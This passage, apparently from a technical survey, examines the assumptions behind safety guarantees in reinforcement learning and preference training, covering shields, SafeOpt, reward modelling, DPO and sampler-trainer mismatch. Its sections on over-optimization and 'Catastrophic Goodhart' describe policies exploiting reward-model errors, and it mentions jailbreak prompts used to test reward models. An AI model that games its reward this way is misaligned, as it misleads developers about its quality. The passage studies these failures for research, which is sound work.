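Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called LoSBO, which decides what is safe without using the statistical model. From a measured value, it subtracts the largest possible measurement error and the largest possible drop in performance over the distance to the new setting. If the result is still above the threshold, LoSBO may try the new setting. In the example, a measurement of 0.8 with an error of at most 0.1 makes every setting within 0.35 of the measured one safe.

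If its assumptions hold, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. Engineers can also tune β freely in LoSBO, because it affects only how efficiently the algorithm searches.

Before the first trial, LoSBO still needs a correct limit on how fast performance can change. If the true limit in the example were 4 instead of 2, a setting 0.35 away could perform as badly as −0.7. An engineer can't safely estimate the limit by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe. It may be possible to derive the limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but there is no known way to do this for the RKHS norm. LoSBO also requires the measurement error to have a known maximum, and the bell-shaped noise in standard statistical models has none.

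LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could explore poorly in some unusual cases, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

### Blocking the action instead of training the policy

Before each move, a shield uses a model of the environment to check whether the learner's chosen action could lead to a bad state. If so, it substitutes a safe action. In the column, a shield would block the move up from cell 1, so the learner could explore with any amount of randomness without going over the cliff.

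A shield's guarantee holds for any policy because the check depends only on the situation, the action and the model. The policy can be a table, a neural network or a random choice, and it can change during training. Shields therefore avoid the problem that undermines most guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, which is that the proof assumes a table but the agent uses a network.

To build a shield, the designer has to know in advance which states are bad and how actions lead to them. The shield also needs the current state as input. A shield built from a wrong model can block harmless actions and allow fatal ones.

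### When absolute safety is impossible

A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state. This is too strict for most random environments. Suppose each move in the column has a 5% chance of going the wrong way. Every action in every cell could then end in a fall, so the shield would block them all.

An alternative is to allow a small risk, say a 10% chance of falling in an episode that starts in cell 2. A simple shield could allow any action that keeps the risk below 10% if the learner behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Moving up from cell 2 passes this test because the risk is then about 5%, and moving up from cell 3 also passes. But a learner that always goes up from cells 2 and 3 and down from cell 1 keeps returning to the edge. It eventually falls in 95% of episodes without ever trying a forbidden action.

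*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields, an established type of probabilistic shield, don't guarantee any limit on the total risk. A δ-shield blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, but it checks each step separately. A shield that guarantees a limit has to take into account the risks that the learner has already run.

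Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee a probabilistic limit and still allow every policy that stays within it. Suppose a coin toss sends the learner to one of two rooms, each with a fatal action and a harmless one, and the limit is a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit. To allow every such policy, a shield would have to allow the fatal action in both rooms, but then it would also allow a policy that takes the fatal action in either room and always dies. The shield's decision depends only on the room the learner is in, not on what the policy would have done in the other, so to guarantee the limit it has to block at least one acceptable policy.

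They then built several shields that compromise in different ways:

- Pessimistic shields assume the worst about everything they can't see. They are safe, but in experiments they allowed only the actions that classical shields allow.
- Optimistic shields assume the best. They blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and their safety guarantee is weak.
- Incremental shields start out strict and use recorded or live behavior to decide which risks to permit. They keep the full safety guarantee and allow much more than the pessimistic ones, but they may need to store a very large number of past situations.

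The guarantees of all these shields still depend on the model. If moves in the column go wrong 20% of the time instead of the modeled 5%, even the safest policy falls in about 25% of episodes that start in cell 1. A shield using the modeled error rate would calculate that risk as 5%.

### Where each design places its trust

| Design | What it limits | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | The average cost of each policy | Estimates from samples, and a very small step |
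| SafeOpt | The performance of every setting it tries | A bound on the function's complexity, and one on its rate of change |
| LoSBO | The performance of every setting it tries | Bounds on the rate of change and the measurement error |
| Shield | Whether, or how often, the learner reaches a bad state | A model of the environment |

CPO needs the least advance knowledge, but it relies on estimates that change with every update and can be very inaccurate, as Ilyas and colleagues found for value networks. Engineers can examine LoSBO's bounds or a shield's model before learning starts, and training the policy can't make them wrong. These guarantees are therefore the easiest to defend, but they are also the hardest to obtain for complex environments, where people often use deep reinforcement learning because they have no good model.

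### The four questions for safety guarantees

CPO does not meet the assumptions under which its theoretical update would keep every policy within the constraint limit. SafeOpt's users have mostly not met its assumptions either, because they replaced the confidence-interval scaling factor used in the proof and could not have calculated the norm of the unknown function. A shield's assumptions are realistic when the environment is simple enough to model accurately.

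Nobody appears to use the version of the Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) update that carries the guarantee. Researchers still use CPO as a standard baseline, but Lagrangian methods are simpler and often keep closer to the constraint limit. Engineers run SafeOpt with a different constant from the one in its proof, while a classical shield can run exactly as its proof describes.

CPO's costs usually end up near the limit, but often above it. SafeOpt's safety guarantee held in simulation when the algorithm had the correct norm, but failed in more than a quarter of runs with a constant of 2. A shield's guarantee holds whenever its model is right, but testing in that same model can't show whether it matches the real world.

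Researchers found CPO's violations within about two years, because Safety Gym records costs as well as rewards. SafeOpt's missing guarantee was harder to notice. At the failure rate Fiedler and colleagues measured, an engineer who ran the program three times would have a 36% chance of seeing no accident, and could easily conclude that the guarantee held.

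## Theorems behind learning from human preferences

A shield or a cost limit works only if someone can define the harm in advance. Nobody has a formula for what makes an answer good, so developers of language models fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Theorems describe when the reward can be recovered from comparisons and the form of the best policy for it. Another result implies that developers can skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. All these results depend on assumptions about how people choose and which answers they have compared.

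### What comparisons reveal

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability p that a person prefers the first. The log-odds of that choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

If people choose as the model assumes and the comparisons link all the answers, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, except that a constant may be added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which answer is best. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if raters compare answers only within a domain, such as code, the scores can't be compared across domains. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves a similar convergence result for neural networks and recommends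 comparing answers of similar quality. It takes a lot of data to tell a five-point lead from a six-point lead, because people would choose the leading answer 99.3% of the time in the first case and 99.8% in the second.

Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure implies a one-point lead in score, so A should lead C by two points and win 88% of the time. If A wins only 73%, no scores fit, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that such scores exist exactly when the log-odds around every loop of three answers sum to zero. Here they sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A bigger network can't remove this error, because it still gives each answer a single score.

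Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting then yields the closest Bradley–Terry model, with more weight on pairs that raters compared more often. In the example, if all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted probabilities are 66% for A over B and 80% for A over C. If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, they are 62% and 73%. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer asked for.

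There are many reasons to expect a poor fit with human raters. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences can drift during labeling, depend on framing, and combine several qualities into one number.

### Two groups of raters, one reward

A reward model's input usually includes the answers but not who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. But the information matters a great deal to the low-income users.

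Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include the information. But users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so its fitted score is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out. Training on this reward teaches the chatbot to leave it out. More data would not help, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

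Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating another answer, and ranking by it can contradict a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward puts B first. The larger group could get A to the top by falsely ranking B last, which gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

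The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the differences between raters behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. But no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Mixed instructions cause the same problem as mixed raters. In an Anthropic dataset, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model.

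| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer and uses the low end. It roughly halved the rate of harmful choices without any information about which instructions each rater had followed.

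### The best policy for a given reward

Once developers have a reward, they train the language model to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective:

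E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescales the results to sum to 100%.

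| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At β = 2, the worst answer is still the most likely. The starting model made A six times as likely as C, and the reward reduces that ratio by a factor of only 2.7. The formula gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence, which need not make the best answer the most likely.

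The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach π*. PPO, the usual training algorithm, may stop short of it, and the network may not be able to represent it.

### Too much optimization

The formula's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the reward, and a learned reward always has errors. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of these errors by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As training increased the learned reward, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then leveled off or fell, a pattern called over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern has remained consistent across training methods and model sizes.

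That experiment did not give a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified problem in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average quality by more than

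σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy close to the starting model can't select very strongly. The second applies because the comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Each doubling of the data therefore adds at most about 0.7 to the KL budget worth using.

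Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model could achieve. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows slow growth but doesn't settle its exact form. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and the gold model's judgments may differ from people's.

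A KL budget that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model without a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The 2.8-billion-parameter version over-optimized severely at KL values that did not cause immediate collapse in the smaller and larger versions.

### Huge errors at a small divergence

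The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to answers the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and if the extreme scores are errors, its answers may be no better than before.

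Suppose the starting model has probability 1/t² of giving an answer whose score is too high by at least t. A policy could give such answers slightly more often and otherwise behave like the starting model. The table compares this with a light-tailed case, where the probability is e^−t.

| Size of error, t | How often the policy exploits it | Average score gained | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
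|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, a policy can exploit larger errors with less KL divergence. With a light tail, exploiting large errors still requires a high KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

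They then checked two open reward models. Scores for text from a language model looked light-tailed, but one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for these models, and a developer can rule it out by capping the reward.

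Ordinary over-optimization is still possible because errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

### Training without a reward model

RLHF is expensive because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons. It uses the expression for the reward from the derivation above:

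r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be impossible to compute for a language model, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. In the three-answer example at β = 1, C's probability rises from 10% to 34.3% and A's falls from 60% to 27.9%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 1.23 for C and −0.77 for A. These differ by 2, which is also the difference between the two rewards.

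DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces π* with the model it is training. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Minimizing it leads to the same policy as RLHF under these premises:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The model can represent any probability distribution over answers, or at least π*.
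- The comparisons cover all relevant answers, and there are enough of them to determine the differences in reward.
- Training finds the minimum of the loss, and RLHF also finds its own optimum.

Language models violate the second premise because they have far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and answers. The other three premises are also doubtful.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

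DPO's loss depends only on the two answers' relative probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer starts at 50%, the rejected one at 40%, and all other answers together at 10%, and training changes these to 20%, 1% and 79%. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.06, even though the preferred answer has become less likely and the model now usually gives an answer that nobody has judged.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely, even when training uses a single prompt with one-word answers. In one test, the language model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never." The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

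They then used DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and the training data favored refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The rates are for the training requests, and new requests showed similar drops. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers had been refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another. Because the model represents similar answers in similar ways, lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers that of the preferred one. The loss fell throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the failure.

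Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their analysis and used it to keep only the 5% of comparisons whose answers differed most from each other. This prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

### When a model can't represent the reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited data from perfect Bradley–Terry raters. In the paper's example, three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single weight θ, which gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start, θ is 0, so each answer has a probability of one-third.

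Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Raters prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, but this lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best. At β = 10, θ becomes 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the correct reward would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 1.02. DPO would do the same if nearly all the comparisons were between the first and second answers.

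When a network has too few weights to fit every preference exactly, DPO prioritizes fitting the pairs that raters compared more often. RLHF takes the reward of every answer into account, but this helps only if the reward was learned correctly, and a reward model trained on the same unbalanced data could also be wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. That condition fails at β = 2 in the three-answer example, where A remains more likely than C. But DPO's substitution still holds there because it is an algebraic identity, so under the other premises both methods reach the same policy. Yang and colleagues have identified a weakness in this shared optimum, and they propose a constraint to correct it.

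Wills and colleagues use the DPO loss to bound how often the policy has shifted toward the preferred answer of a pair, relative to the starting model. This share falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. Even a perfect share would not ensure that the preferred answers had become more likely, as Razin and colleagues found.

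### Coverage and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, has a theory of what a learner can safely conclude from limited data. The theory measures how well the data cover a policy by how much more often the policy gives its answers than the model that produced the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a coefficient equal to the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the answers that the policy π gives, so a lower coefficient means better coverage. In the three-answer example, the coefficient is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 for always giving A and 1/0.1 = 10 for always giving C.

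A learner that maximizes its estimated reward needs good data coverage of every policy it might choose, because it could otherwise pick an overrated answer. Pessimism removes this requirement by lowering the estimates for answers with little data. If a well-tested answer scores 0.7 ± 0.05 and a rare one scores 0.9 ± 0.5, a pessimistic learner compares 0.65 with 0.4 and picks the first. UCB1 instead raises its estimates for uncertain options, since it can try them and correct its mistakes, which an offline learner can't do because it can't collect more data.

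Pessimism gives a much stronger guarantee. The learner can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and it is never much worse than the model that produced the data. According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear preference problems in 2023. They also showed that PPO and DPO need coverage of all policies in that setting.

The KL penalty is too weak to provide the same protection. If a policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, as in the heavy-tailed example, but the coverage coefficient is about 101. Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio, not just its logarithm. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm.

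Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs data with good coverage only of the policy it is compared with. The proof applies to large policy classes, not just linear ones, but it still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model that can represent the target policy. It would not apply to the example from Gopalan and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have the same guarantee for preferences that don't follow Bradley–Terry.

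Adding a term to DPO for preferred answers helped in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, but it does not provide this guarantee for realistic language models. A developer therefore can't assume that the term will prevent over-optimization elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing text. It is unclear whether any developer has used it to train a deployed model. If none has, difficulty of implementation would not be the reason, because χPO requires only a one-line change.

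### What replaces the guarantees in practice

Developers rely on the Bradley–Terry formula to turn comparisons into a training signal, and on the KL-regularized optimum to justify DPO's loss. They don't need the fitted reward to match people's true preferences, as long as training on it improves the model before its errors start to make the model worse.

The theorems don't predict when over-optimization will begin, so developers have to measure it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists early stopping and a KL penalty as remedies for over-optimization, which can appear in DPO before the first pass through the data ends. A model whose training stops early has not reached π*, so the formula for the optimum does not describe it. Some developers also adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This controls the model's distance from the reference model, but not the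 errors within that distance.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers not to trust a high reward-model score, and to test the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. These checks can catch failures that don't show up in the loss, such as the drop in refusals, but only for the kinds of prompts the developer thinks to include.

### The four questions for learned preferences

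The premises rarely hold in full. Raters disagree for reasons that aren't in the reward model's input, language models can't represent every policy, and comparisons cover a tiny share of possible answers. The assumption of light-tailed rewards looks more realistic, at least for the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

Bradley–Terry reward models, KL penalties and DPO are standard among developers, unlike the conservative updates behind TRPO. Pessimistic methods such as χPO have better guarantees, but there is little evidence that developers use them outside research.

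Training on preferences often makes models more helpful, but this does not show that it recovers the true reward or reaches the optimal policy. With over-optimization, answers can get worse as the learned reward rises. DPO can also make a model less likely to give the answers people preferred, even on its training data.

Researchers noticed over-optimization because they had a second reward model to compare against. The fall in refusal rates was just as easy to measure, but it did not show up in DPO's loss. The problem with mixed groups of raters is harder to detect, because a reward model can predict most people's choices correctly and still rank the answers in the wrong order.

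## The requirement of data from the current policy

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but in much of the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason, the model writes new answers throughout training. The policy gradient theorem requires this because it describes an average over the current policy's actions. Large training systems subtly violate this requirement because one program writes the answers and another computes the gradients, and the two assign different probabilities to the same text even when they load the same weights.

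A related problem arises in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, because the learner's mistakes can lead it into situations that the expert's data never covered. A remedy proposed in 2010 is to collect data from the learner's current policy, and developers of language models now use a version of it.

### Equal rewards, unequal updates

Suppose a model has to write one of two tokens, A or B, and a single weight sets the log-odds of A. The model currently gives each token a probability of 50%. Under the policy gradient, writing A raises the weight by 0.5 times the reward, and writing B lowers it by 0.5 times the reward. If both tokens earn a reward of 1, these changes cancel on average, which is correct because neither token is better than the other.

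If the tokens instead come from a slightly different policy that writes A 60% of the time, the average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The model then learns to prefer A, although both tokens are equally good.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each push by p/q, where p is the token's probability under the policy in training and q is its probability under the policy that generated it. A is weighted by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and B by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which brings the average push back to zero. Website operators use the same method to evaluate a new policy from old logs.

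As with those logs, the correction is exact on average, but rare choices can get very large weights. Practitioners therefore cap the weights, often at 2, which restores some of the error. If the other policy writes B 10% of the time, B's weight should be 5. Capping it at 2 leaves an average push of 0.15, compared with 0.4 without weighting.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem in a trained language model. A few tokens with extreme weights made the paper's bound on the error of exact weighting more than twenty times its bound for no correction.

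Long answers make the problem worse, because the weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' weights. A thousand tokens with a weight of 1.01 each give the answer a weight of about 21,000. Most programs therefore weight each token separately. This corrects the probability of the next token given the text so far, but not the probability of having reached that text.

### Two programs and one model

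Generating text can take about 80% of the time in this kind of training, according to a system analysis cited in *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore generate answers with a program built for speed, the sampler, and compute gradients with a separate one, the trainer.

The two programs may add the same numbers in a different order, and because computers round after each addition, the totals can differ. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Training normally uses 16 bits or more, so each error is much smaller, but the errors build up from layer to layer. Even changing the number of answers processed together can alter the order of the additions.

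Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. They send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so a tiny difference can switch the token to a different expert and change the output much more than it otherwise would.

Developers sometimes widen the gap on purpose. Qiu and colleagues generated answers with 8-bit numbers, which raised throughput by up to 44%. An 8-billion-parameter model lost noticeable accuracy without importance weights, but with weights capped at 2 it did about as well as a model trained on answers from a 16-bit sampler.

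Asynchronous training creates a gap for a different reason. Some coding tasks take minutes and others take hours or days, so developers let the trainer continue while the sampler finishes its answers. By the time an answer reaches the trainer, the weights that produced it are out of date. Numerical errors and stale weights need separate remedies. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a system that generates and trains with one program and one copy of the weights. This leaves only small numerical differences, but answers that began before an update are still stale.

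### A run with no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the effect of the numerical gap alone. Its sampler, VeXact, uses the trainer's model code and fixes the order of additions, so the sampler and trainer give every token exactly the same probability. The paper compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used sampler, and kept everything else the same.

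The first experiment used the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch, to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The vLLM run improved at first but declined after step 280. Validation used problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Run | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
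| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Like PPO, GRPO divides a token's new probability by its old one. Developers can take the old probability from the trainer, which is called recomputation, or from the sampler, which is called bypass.

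Recomputation and bypass both failed. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero.

Under recomputation, the KL estimates that developers use to monitor training stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. These estimates compared the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones and did not use the sampler's. A developer would have seen the reward falling, but the flat KL estimates would have been a reason to look elsewhere for the cause.

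Bypass uses the sampler's probabilities, but the gradient still comes from the trainer, so an update that helps in the trainer may not help in the sampler. The team checked this over the first ten steps of a run on school-level mathematics problems. With vLLM, 17.3% of tokens' probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantages, compared with none with VeXact.

This is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run, because nothing else differed, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The mixture-of-experts comparison used one random seed, although the GRPO result held for two more seeds and for a small Llama model. All the training data were mathematics problems. Marek and Ryabinin trained a closely related 30-billion-parameter model with a mildly quantized sampler, which used slightly lower precision, and training remained stable for 800 steps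 without correction.

### Why small errors add up

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on text that a completely different model wrote without this kind of instability. Marek and Ryabinin explain the difference by splitting the policy gradient into two parts. One depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other, which they call drift, pulls the trainer toward the sampler when the expected reward is positive, whether or not the sampler's choices were better.

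In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher's distribution is fixed, so the model stops moving toward it once the two match. In reinforcement learning, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights, so its distribution changes too. Suppose two tokens always earn the same reward, but the sampler's odds of writing one of them, A, are always 1.5 times the trainer's. The trainer's probability of A starts at 50% and moves toward the sampler's 60%, but the sampler's probability then rises as well. With a step size of 1, the trainer's probability of A passes 90% after about 37 updates.

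GRPO compares each reward with the group average, which removes the drift in this example because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. In longer answers, a good start makes the expected advantage positive, and the drift returns for the tokens that follow.

Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which subtracts the average push expected from the sampler. In the original example, the sampler picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the average push is 0.1. Subtracting it lowers A's push from 0.5 to 0.4 and B's from −0.5 to −0.6. The pushes then cancel exactly on average, and no weight can become extreme.

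Score centering is less accurate when the tokens earn different rewards. If only A earns a reward of 1, the correct average push is 0.25 and centering gives 0.24. But if the sampler produces A 90% of the time, centering gives only 0.09, while uncapped importance weighting still gives 0.25. Centering therefore suits a small, steady gap better than a large one.

### Matching the correction to the cause

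In October 2026, Li, Zhou and Lan tested this distinction in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles, with either an 8-bit sampler or a sampler that kept the initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training on data from the current policy.

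| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering did best with the 8-bit sampler and much worse with the stale one, and no correction made up for 40 steps of stale weights. The 8-bit sampler's log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token throughout training. The stale sampler's difference from the trainer's grew with every update, and the errors this caused affected the next update.

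Importance weights also stop working once they become too uneven. Li and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which estimates the fraction of a batch that still contributes information. If half the tokens have a weight of 0 and the other half have a weight of 2, the effective sample size is one half. In their 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11, and from then on the weighted run moved away from the on-policy one.

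Their method centers the numerical error, clips the importance weights that correct for staleness, and copies new model weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. On the smaller model, it reached 31.7% with the stale sampler, about the same as capped importance weights with centering. On the larger model, copying the model weights prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. A KL estimate based on the sampler's text did not detect those collapses.

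Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO trained well with a stale sampler, but in the October tests it ended with zero accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the denominator of PPO's ratio. Their PPO used the trainer's probabilities from just before each batch as the denominator, so clipping could not limit the much larger gap between the trainer's current weights and the sampler's old ones.

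In September 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed a cap for numerical errors that becomes stricter as the model's probability for a token rises. At one setting, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.1 for one with 90%. On each of their three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared.

The VeXact team came closest to the matched run by combining two older remedies: capping the token weights and discarding answers whose total mismatch was too large. But discarded answers may contain useful information, and without a matched run for comparison, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

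### Giving up the premise

In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) took a different approach and designed a method, OAPL, for data from an older policy. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also underlies DPO, but measures the divergence from the sampler. For a prompt x and an answer y, the formula gives

β log(π(y | x)/π_sampler(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V(x)

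where V(x) can be estimated from the rewards of a group of the sampler's answers. OAPL trains the model to make the two sides equal. With β = 1, suppose one answer in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. V is then 0.36, so training aims to multiply the correct answer's probability by 1.9 and the others' by 0.7.

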